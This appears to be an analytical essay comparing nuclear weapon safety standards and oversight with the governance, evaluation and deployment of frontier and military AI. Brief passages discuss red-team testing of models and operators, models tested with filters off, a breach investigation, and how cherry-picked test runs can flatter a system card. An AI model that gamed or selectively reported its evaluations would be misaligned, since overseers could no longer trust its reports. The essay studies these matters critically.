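A nuclear weapon is idle for almost all of its life, so a switch that blocks it usually does little to reduce its military effect. An autonomous weapon is useful because it acts, so each time it holds back, it may miss a target or leave soldiers exposed.

The conventional standard is much closer to the nuclear one when the conventional weapon is also idle. If an army owns a million artillery shells that exactly meet the fuze limit of one in a million, and a shell that explodes in storage kills ten people, the army should expect about ten deaths over the shells' lifetime. If 5,000 nuclear weapons exactly meet their limit of one in a billion, and a detonation would kill a million people, the expected toll is five deaths.

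The two limits therefore allow similar losses while weapons are in storage. The rules differ most for weapons in use, and the nuclear limits do not cover whom a weapon kills when its use is properly ordered. Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing idle nuclear weapons with autonomous weapons in use.

The military has also been less strict about nuclear safety when safety measures reduced performance. The Navy's W88 missile warhead does not contain insensitive high explosive, a type that is very hard to set off by accident. According to Mello, using it would have reduced the warhead's yield, the missile's range or the number of warheads the missile could carry. In 1993 John Deutch, a senior defence official, told Congress that replacing the explosive was not worth more than $3 billion.

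The history of the bomber force supports this point. For decades the Air Force kept armed bombers on alert, even though about 84% of serious nuclear weapon accidents had involved aircraft. In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and their weapons went into storage. The weapons were as destructive as before, but keeping them ready had become less valuable.

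### A forbidden event that people can define

"No wrong target" is much harder to define than "no nuclear yield", which describes one physical event that instruments can confirm or rule out. If an autonomous weapon kills a man carrying a rifle, honest investigators could disagree about whether he was a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and whether he was trying to surrender.

A clear definition makes a numerical limit possible, but not necessarily strict. An unexploded submunition is about as easy to define as a nuclear yield, yet the Pentagon's limit allows up to 1% of submunitions to fail to explode.

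### Few designs and one owner

The United States has few types of nuclear weapon, so its engineers can study each one closely. Mello estimated that perhaps two dozen nuclear tests would be enough to add safer explosive and fire-resistant plutonium cores throughout the planned arsenal. An army that buys many kinds of drone and keeps changing their software could not give each version the same attention.

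The government also owns every American nuclear weapon and sets one limit for all of them, so a laboratory cannot win business by offering a cheaper bomb that does not meet it. Money and a monopoly make a strict standard possible but do not guarantee it. The government had both in 1990, when about half the stockpile still lacked ENDS.

### Why it took so long

Strict practice followed accidents, embarrassment and years of pressure from engineers. The weapons' extreme destructiveness and mostly idle state cannot explain why it came when it did, because both were already true in 1960. The Goldsboro crash in 1961 "scared the hell out of" Robert McNamara, then the new defence secretary, according to a passage Weaver quotes. Walske set his limits in 1968. Sandia developed ENDS in 1972, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1977.

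The pressure continued long afterwards. Mello writes that in May 1990 the directors of the three weapon laboratories came close to telling senators that one air-launched missile was too dangerous to deploy in peacetime. Later that year, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than experts had believed. By 1995, 34 years after Goldsboro, the government was retiring the last weapons without ENDS.

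Accidents alone probably would not have produced this standard. Mello knew of nobody injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, though he noted that no one had studied the health of the clean-up crews. The accidents alarmed people because of what the next one might do. The severity of a possible accident was therefore the best reason for a strict standard, and the accidents that had already happened persuaded officials to act on it. The standard was practical because weapons sit idle for long periods and the event to be prevented is clearly defined.

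### Whether the money is well spent

Some critics think the government can spend too much on weapon safety. Mello, writing for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, argued for the best overall level of safety, which may be lower than the highest possible level. He cited a calculation by the physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel that about 1,000 people would eventually die of cancer if the conventional explosive in ten W88 warheads went off at a submarine base upwind of Seattle and scattered plutonium.

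Fetter and von Hippel assumed, for the sake of argument, that this accident had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The average toll would then be one death a year. Putting safer explosive in about 3,000 warheads would cost around $1 billion, which they converted to about $100 million per death avoided. (That implies about ten years of benefit.)

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
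| Safer explosive in submarine warheads | About $100 million |
| Kidney dialysis | $400,000 |
| Highway improvements | $30,000 to $300,000 |
| Cancer screening | $20,000 to $140,000 |

The Navy then made the accident much less likely by loading missiles and warheads into submarines separately, so the new explosive would have been even worse value. Mello added that rebuilding warheads would endanger factory workers and produce dangerous waste, and that redesigned warheads would be less reliable without nuclear tests. He suspected that the laboratories were promoting safety to protect their funding after the Cold War.

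One reply is that average deaths are a poor measure of a catastrophe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes an example from Chauncey Starr, the pioneer of risk analysis. On one scale of values, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. Starr thought autocracies were more likely to treat social cost as directly proportional to expected harm. His example shows that equal totals of harm need not be equally acceptable, though it does not settle how to value a destroyed city.

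The comparison also omits deterrence. An accident that turned the public or an ally against nuclear weapons could leave the country without a force it relies on to prevent war. Mello would give this risk little weight, because he considers nuclear deterrence counterproductive in the long run.

Fetter and von Hippel's calculation was about plutonium, and both replies are stronger for nuclear explosions. Suppose a detonation would kill a million people, and a $1 billion programme cuts the chance of an accidental one over the arsenal's lifetime from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The programme avoids about 999 expected deaths, at roughly $1 million each. But if the chance is already one in 100,000, which is about Mello's figure for the whole arsenal over the decades after 1995, spending the same $1 billion to remove it completely avoids only ten expected deaths, at $100 million each.

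The critics therefore have a good case against further refinements to an arsenal that is already quite safe, but a much weaker one against the original work on ENDS, which was done when the risk was probably far higher.

### How frontier AI compares

| Factor | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failure | A destroyed city, possibly a war | Usually much smaller | Disputed, possibly worse than nuclear |
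| Political stakes | Very high | Considerable | High and probably rising |
| Use | Almost always idle | Valuable when acting | Constant |
| Forbidden event | One physical event | Depends on context and law | Many events, often dependent on context |
| Designs and owners | Few designs, one government | Many designs and suppliers | A few rich companies, frequent new versions |

Experts disagree about whether frontier AI could cause harm as severe as nuclear weapons could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes existential threats among the catastrophic risks it is meant to manage, and it sets a threshold for models that could help build biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option* argues that the existential risks are speculative and that AI is "not itself a weapon". People who accept the higher estimates of severity have a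 much stronger reason to want nuclear-style limits than people who don't.

Even if the higher estimates are right, AI lacks most of the conditions that made strictness practical for weapons. Customers use models all day, so an overcautious safeguard repeatedly interferes with legitimate use.

The forbidden events are also hard to define. Anthropic's earlier policy relied on capability thresholds. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that these had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

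Even the wording of a threshold caused confusion, much as the missing unit did in the nuclear requirements of the 1960s. The threshold concerned a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that this meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, not researchers' productivity.

AI is closer to the nuclear case because it has a small number of wealthy developers. But these developers compete with one another, and some safeguards may be beyond the ability of any private company. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that reaching RAND's highest security level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

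### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

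The new policy calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others do not change, the total falls from 5% to 4%. But if the pause sends customers and researchers to the other four, and each then adds 1.3 points, the total rises to 5.2%. In this example, the pause raises the total risk if it makes each rival more than 25% riskier. That effect is hard to measure, and a company selling a product has a commercial reason to assume it is large.

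Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, where commercial pressure is likely to be greatest.

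The change was smaller than it first appeared. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The company also kept its existing protections. But for future safeguards, Anthropic now starts from a lower standard than before and will raise it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

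Williams and Freund were initially critical but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also thought the old promise gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold with burdensome consequences. Anthropic cited ambiguous thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation as well as competition. Still, the policy is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at a company that had made safety part of its reputation.

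Some later decisions went against competitive pressure. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly.

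In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a company can improve the industry by setting an example that competitors have to match, and that this works best when the company leads. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that staying in the lead also encourages competitors to race.

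The November delays were voluntary, and Anthropic could end them when it chose, but a weapon laboratory must meet the Walske criteria.

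## How nuclear organisations assure AI in their own work

The weapon laboratories that must meet the Walske criteria have started to use AI in design and office work. Their rules for it show what people trained in surety will accept from a component that learned its behaviour from data. The use of AI in attack warning is disputed, and governments have promised that humans will decide whether to launch.

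### From simulated fires to machine learning

Sandia's work on trusted AI grew out of computer simulation. Engineers assess a warhead partly by simulating accidents, and someone has to judge whether a simulation is credible. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) builds on more than 20 years of such judgements at the weapon laboratories.

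The laboratories use three main kinds of evidence. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its results with the real world. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the answer could be. For a warhead in a fuel fire, an engineer might check the heat calculation for programming errors, compare it with test fires, and then work out how much the weak link's temperature could vary with the wind and the amount of fuel.

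Sandia grades this evidence on a 2007 scale, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. If a simulation only helps engineers explore an idea, their own judgement is enough. If they will use it to certify a weapon, they must treat every source of uncertainty thoroughly, make no significant assumptions and submit the work to independent reviewers.

Acquesta wants to adapt this scale to machine learning, and Sandia has a five-year goal of moving towards a certification process for trusted AI. Validation and uncertainty quantification transfer fairly well to machine learning. Verification is harder, because a neural network is not built from equations that a checker could compare it with. In theory, a large enough network can approximate almost any mathematical function, but training may produce a poor approximation. Sandia also often has little data and needs predictions for conditions the data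 don't cover, where a learned model is least trustworthy.

An epidemic model serves as Acquesta's example of a mixed approach:

change in infections = known equations + learned correction

The known equations for how a disease spreads leave something out, such as the effect of quarantine, and a neural network learns the missing part from the data. The prediction may improve, but the analyst now has to allow for errors in the network's parameters and design as well as in the original equations. Acquesta warns that adding the network can introduce new sources of uncertainty while reducing the old one.

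Other Sandia researchers, Smith, Martinez and colleagues, look at testing whole systems in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. They describe the evaluation of learned models as a gap in current practice. They propose that an independent team compare the training data with data from where the system will operate, retrain the model if possible, attack the software around it, and then report on expected performance, weaknesses and possible repairs. The report would be useful to a buyer, but it would not support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

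### Grading ChatGPT on nuclear science

Users also need to know how far to rely on an AI system for a particular job. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) offers a scorecard for this. An expert grades the system from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, and the system must meet every criterion for a grade to earn it.

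The researchers, most of them at Sandia, graded ChatGPT running GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. Its task was to answer nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. For comparison, they graded PhaseNet, a specialised model that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings.

| Dimension | What a high grade requires | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
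|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Measured performance on the actual task, with its uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | Measured errors as data and conditions change | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users who understand how the system reaches its answers | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Tested protection against misuse and tampering | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | A tested interface and thorough training | 3 | 1 |

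ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but nobody had systematically tested it on nuclear questions. Steinmetz and colleagues knew of only one public set of 100 such questions. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would show only that the error rate was probably below 3%. ChatGPT got the lowest grade for transparency because outsiders could not examine its weights, although it could offer explanations of its answers afterwards.

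PhaseNet got a higher grade for performance because researchers had tested it on Italian earthquake data. They expect it to find about 80% of the wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points. The grade measures how well researchers know this rate, whether or not the rate is good enough. A system that misses one arrival in five can therefore outscore a more accurate one that nobody has tested on the task.

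This makes sense for a tool meant to help users decide how much to trust an answer. But the scorecard has no pass mark, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. An AI system could earn the top grade on all five dimensions and still be too unreliable for a warhead. Someone would have to set a limit on failures, as Walske did, and show that the system met it.

### Design, maintenance and office work

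AI is spreading quickly in work far from the launch decision. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* describes a two-day summit that drew more than 600 participants. Sandia had about nine AI projects for nuclear security, all funded by NNSA. One manager looked forward to never writing reports again. Chrisma Jackson, a director, told hesitant colleagues that "not taking a risk is a risk". The Pentagon's counter-drone memo makes a similar argument about delay.

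The NNSA also uses AI to simulate warheads and study how they age, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The proposal rates this less risky than using AI in warning systems, though a poorly secured model could leak weapon data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, likewise lists warhead design and weapon safety among the uses with clear value and minimal risk.

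Both may understate the risk of using AI in design. A mistake in a learned simulation could affect every weapon of one type, a common-cause failure that might go unnoticed for decades. The main protection is time, which lets engineers repeat a calculation with a conventional program, test the part and ask another laboratory to review it. An AI model that suggests 100 alloys for testing is therefore much safer than one whose prediction replaces the test.

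In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, gives six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky. The table applies them to two uses. The answers are our own judgements.

| Condition | Predicting when a part will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | No close equivalent |
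| People have time to review the result | Yes | Perhaps minutes |
| Someone can check it against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | For false alarms, but there are no real nuclear attacks to test on |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Only if crews keep up the older methods |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Only before missiles are launched |

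Lin would have officials look at how many of the six conditions a use meets, because the conditions are too different to combine into one score. This count could mislead officials if a use met five conditions and failed only the first, because a possible nuclear war should probably outweigh the other five.

Lin also thinks AI could improve human control of weapons. The personnel reliability programme requires continuous evaluation of everyone it certifies, which produces more information than supervisors can easily read. AI could pick out warning signs for a person to review. It could also help guards confirm someone's identity, for example by recognising how the person walks.

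### Warning of an attack

American early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, but people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could reduce false alarms by comparing the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or by recognising that a sensor was faulty. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

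In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. A realistic tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real. Only someone who could look beyond that data would have known it was not, so an operator who relies on the same data as the AI system is not an independent safeguard.

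Real attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year and the system detects every attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that the system was right 99.99% of the time might believe the alarm anyway. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to trust a machine too much.

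Shanahan worries most about AI outside the official command system. An analyst might use a chatbot to help write an intelligence summary, and that summary might shape the options a president receives without anyone mentioning the chatbot. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Finding every route by which AI could influence those options would be difficult, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other networks feed into them.

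Experts disagree about whether AI is already in the command system. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put it there directly, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The two may define AI differently. Officials would need to agree on a definition before they could enforce a rule keeping AI out of the command system.

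### Promises about launch decisions

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised that people will keep control, but their promises cover different steps.

| Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
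| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions |

The 2022 American policy covers information most broadly, because it includes the actions that inform a decision. France has endorsed similar wording. Section 1638, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, sets a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The quoted phrase does not specify how much the people taking those actions must know or whether they must be able to question the order.

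In a 2024 statement, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House wording and calls the statement a first for the two countries. The statement is not binding, and neither is UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, which addresses the same subject.

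The United States and China went somewhat further in autumn 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled AI talks for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

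Bessent's version covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but "major" and "involved" are vague, and it comes from a television interview. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports a more general statement, in which Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

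Lin doubts that countries could verify a ban on AI in nuclear command. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software running on a computer, and a government could hide a program from inspectors. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command therefore depends mostly on each government's interest in keeping a machine from starting a war.

### Keeping AI away from the trigger

Nuclear organisations have so far dealt with AI mainly by keeping it out of the launch decision, so they have not had to prove it safe. This fits the way they design weapons, since ENDS begins with isolation. Excluding AI also has few drawbacks here, because a president may never order a launch and would gain little from automating the order.

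But a rule about who gives the order does not control what information that person receives. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human is still "in the loop" because the leader decides, but the leader has nothing else to base the decision on. Coded locks would not stop a mistaken order from the president either, because it would come with the right code.

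Lin therefore prefers terms such as "meaningful human control" or the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. These terms are vague, but they focus on what the person must be able to do. A more concrete test would be whether the leader's advisers can, in the time available, reach their own conclusion from a source independent of the AI.

That time depends partly on a country's forces. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before incoming weapons arrive. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would face less danger from a false alarm. Removing them would reduce the risk however reliable the AI was, but it would also change the country's ability to deter an attack. Lin does not take a position on whether to remove them.

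The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common method for assessing AI before it is used in warhead work or nuclear command. Testers would use data like that in the real job to measure how often a model invents false information. They would watch operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and try out attacks on both the model and its operators. The proposal would also add the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, whose current members have little AI expertise.

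These tests would help to expose automation bias, which a test of the model alone would miss. But the proposal sets no failure rate at which officials must reject a system, so it leaves open how much risk the Council should accept.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The 1992 Kirkpatrick commission conducted such a review in the United States, and it led the US Navy to lock up its submarine captains' keys.

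Isabelle Williams argues in the Initiative's article that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that most people who build frontier models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, as well as access to the intelligence and conventional military systems that worry Shanahan. It would also have to conduct reviews more often than the Kirkpatrick commission did, because analysts' AI tools can change within months.

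## Secrecy and outside checking of safety claims

Hardly anyone outside the government can check whether a weapon meets the limits on accidental nuclear detonation. The Walske criteria, the four safety standards and the general principles of ENDS are public, but the fault trees, test results and computer models for a particular warhead are mostly secret. A citizen can know that the permitted risk is one in a million per accident but cannot tell whether the real figure is closer to one in a thousand.

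### Who checks a weapon from the inside

Several official groups review each weapon. In 1990, Sidney Drell's panel examined how these groups worked and found that their members often had a stake in what the reviews concluded.

| Group | Job | Why it was not independent |
|---|---|---|
| Project Officers Group | Coordinated work on a weapon, including design choices that affect safety | The service that would use the weapon chaired it, and most members reported to that service |
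| Nuclear Weapons System Safety Group | Checked the weapon system against the safety standards and wrote its safety rules | The same |
| Weapons Safety Committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council | Took safety problems to the Council | Members worked for those who developed and operated the weapons, and few were nuclear weapon experts |

The law required a serving admiral or general to hold the post that chaired the third group. In 1990 the chair was a one-star admiral, and some members had two stars. The Drell panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest, because an officer who pressed an awkward safety problem might have to contradict people who outranked him.

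Inspections are a separate check, but the services largely inspect their own units, and they examine crews and procedures more than designs. The wing at Malmstrom passed an inspection at about the time its officers were sharing test answers.

Insiders do find serious faults. Sandia's engineers, for example, discovered how badly ordinary components behaved in fires. But fixing the weapons required the military's approval and money from Congress, and few people outside the system knew enough to press for either.

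### What officials told the public

After accidents, the military sounded far more confident than its engineers. Weaver quotes a March 1966 *New York Times* article in which officials called an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially impossible" and said it could be ruled out completely. The article appeared two months after the crash at Palomares, when the Pentagon had already known about the Goldsboro accident for five years.

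Parker Jones's 1969 memo about the single switch at Goldsboro stayed secret for 44 years. Eric Schlosser obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request, and *The Guardian* published it in September 2013. The 1957 study of acceptable accident risks took even longer to emerge. Schlosser obtained that too, through a request that Hellman's post for the Federation of American Scientists calls "laborious".

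Publishing the memo in 2013 probably helped no enemy, because engineers had long stopped relying on the safety switch it described. But publication also came too late to affect the decisions for which the memo was relevant. In the 1970s and 1980s, Sandia's engineers were struggling to get safer switches into the stockpile, and voters who had heard that an accident was essentially impossible had no reason to support them.

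### The Drell panel

The dispute became public on 23 May 1990. Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of warhead had had safety problems but that all were now safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), testimony from the directors of the three weapon laboratories undercut that conclusion. A Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990) reports that the scientists unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, off bombers on alert. Their advice seemed to surprise both departments.

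It should not have surprised them, because people had been raising concerns about the SRAM-A since 1974. They worried that a fire or a collision near a runway could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Just over two weeks after the hearing, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missile from bombers on alert. Sixteen years of internal warnings had not led to that decision, but the Cold War was also ending, so publicity may not have been the only reason for it.

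In June the House Armed Services Committee asked Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes for an independent review. All three were physicists who had long advised the government, and Foster had once run the Livermore weapon laboratory. None of them was responsible for the weapons under review. The committee let them decide what they needed, and the energy secretary promised full cooperation. They received briefings and visited a submarine base in Georgia and the bomber base at Minot, but had no chance to see Army weapons in the field. In December they published their general findings and put their assessment of individual weapons in a secret section.

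According to the public part, only 52% of the stockpile had ENDS and only 25% had insensitive high explosive. Most weapons would need modification or retirement to meet modern criteria. The panel found that nobody had the data for a credible safety analysis of some weapons, so the government could not have shown that those weapons met the Walske limits even if they did.

Some of the older evidence designers had relied on came from two-dimensional models of how an accidental explosion would develop. Over the previous three years, three-dimensional calculations on better computers had shown that these models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed.

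The panel blamed the organisation as well as the hardware. It complained that known, serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. The Energy Department's most senior weapons post had been vacant or held by an acting head for more than three years. An earlier review group, led by Gordon Moe, had warned the department in 1988 that "attention to safety has waned".

The panel's main recommendations were:

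- A joint "Red Team" from both departments should challenge the design and handling of every weapon. Nobody who had helped to develop a weapon could serve on its team, and the team could take an unresolved dispute as far as the two secretaries.
- A small advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers should oversee all surety reviews and report directly to both secretaries.
- The Energy Department should chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever it discussed safety, because the other two of its three members came from the Pentagon.
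- Every weapon should have ENDS, and every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft should also have insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant core.
- The laboratories should collect the data for a safety analysis before developing a new weapon.

The panel wanted the burden of proof in any dispute to fall on those who claimed a weapon was safe, even if nobody had shown it to be unsafe. A safety case starts from the same presumption.

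The Trident II missile was the hardest case. Its W88 warheads lacked insensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. In 1983 officials had judged that safer explosive would bring little benefit because the Navy's missiles were so isolated. The panel estimated that using it might mean carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, or losing perhaps 10% of the range. Production had stopped for other reasons. The panel asked for a prompt national review of whether to use the pause to redesign the missile, but the government kept the existing explosive.

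The panel had more success elsewhere. Mello wrote in 1995 that most of its concerns had been resolved, largely because weapons were retired. Many of them would have been retired anyway as the arsenal shrank, so it is hard to say how much the panel itself achieved. But it did give Congress an account of the stockpile that neither department had an incentive to write.

### Britain stops publishing

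The Drell panel modelled its advisory committee on Britain's Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee, as Alan Clark, a British defence minister, later confirmed to Parliament. The Ministry of Defence also published annual reports for ten years from Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees warheads and submarine reactors.

According to The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*, the reports for 2005 to 2015 raised regulatory risks 86 times and rated 13 of them high priority. The most persistent risk was a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers, which the 2014–15 report called "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety". A reader can learn these facts without learning anything about how a warhead works.

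The ministry stopped publishing the reports in 2017. When Peter Burt, a researcher and campaigner, asked for the 2015–16 report, the ministry replied that publication would make its regulators less frank. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom-of-information law, rejected this argument in its *Decision notice* (2018). The ICO noted that the ministry had published earlier reports with few or no redactions and the regulator had not become less candid. But it let the ministry remove passages on national security grounds.

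The dispute then went to a tribunal, which held some sessions without Burt and sided with the ministry. The judge accepted that an enemy could combine small facts from many sources, which he called a "mosaic effect". He also thought Russia had become more aggressive and that new reports would cover submarines still in development. He had heard no evidence that a hostile state had ever used the published reports. The civil nuclear regulator had privately told the ministry that it disagreed with the decision to stop publishing.

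In a later reply to a request remaining from Burt's case for the advice given to ministers, the Ministry of Defence (2023) withheld some material partly because it could lead to "further anti-nuclear arguments from the Scottish Government". This explanation had little to do with Russia. Britain bases its nuclear submarines in Scotland, whose government wants them removed. British law allows officials to protect relations between governments within the country, but critics fear this use of secrecy most because it keeps information from people who might use it in a political argument.

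The Ministry of Defence still withholds a good deal of nuclear safety information. In February 2026 the ICO let it keep back details of "nuclear site events" at the Faslane submarine base, although the ministry had missed the legal deadline for replying (*Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)*, ICO, 2026). The ministry has told Parliament that ministers still receive independent assessments, but The Ferret's *MoD keeps Trident’s official safety assessments secret* notes that the regulator making them is part of the ministry, unlike the civil nuclear regulator.

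### What secrecy protects

The best argument for secrecy is that safety information can also help an attacker. A full analysis of a warhead would show which parts matter most, what they can withstand and which kinds of accident worry the designers. A saboteur could use this information, and some of it would help a country trying to build its own weapon. Publishing the weak points of a weapon that will stay in service for another decade could make it less safe.

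The argument for secrecy applies much better to design details than to staffing, overdue repairs or the share of the stockpile that meets the standard. The Drell panel published that share while the weapons were still in service.

Even when a weapon's safety analysis is secret, outsiders with security clearances can read it, question the engineers and publish a conclusion that reveals nothing secret, so the people in charge of the weapon need not be the only ones who judge it. The public has to trust these outsiders, which is easier if someone other than the department under review chose them and they can disagree with it publicly. Drell's panel met both conditions. Britain's regulator also sees the secret evidence, but its conclusions are no longer public.

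### Published results from private models

AI developers keep secrets mainly for commercial reasons. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could run the model, and one that learned its training methods could copy them. Yet companies publish some results that no weapon laboratory would. The Pentagon does not release failure rates for the strong links in a named warhead, but a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, lists many of the model's failure rates, along with the dangers the company tested for and the main safeguards.

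A reader of a system card still depends on the company's choice of tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule 5% of the time, and the company tests it 50 times. The chance of a perfect result is about 8%. If the company tries ten versions of the test and reports only the best result, the chance that it can report a perfect one rises to about 55%. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team may honestly decide that the other nine versions had flaws. An outsider would need to see all ten results to judge the reported one.

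Outsiders can test a public model, but they usually cannot test it with its filters off or examine versions the company uses only internally. Some test results are also secret for the same reason as weapon data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says that the NNSA tests the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks and that Anthropic does not publish the findings.

As in the nuclear weapons program, some outsiders have begun to get privileged access to check AI safety claims. AISI tests models with their filters off and has published results much less favorable than the developer's. Investigators from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI set the limits of their inquiry, whereas Congress appointed the Drell panel and let it decide what to examine.

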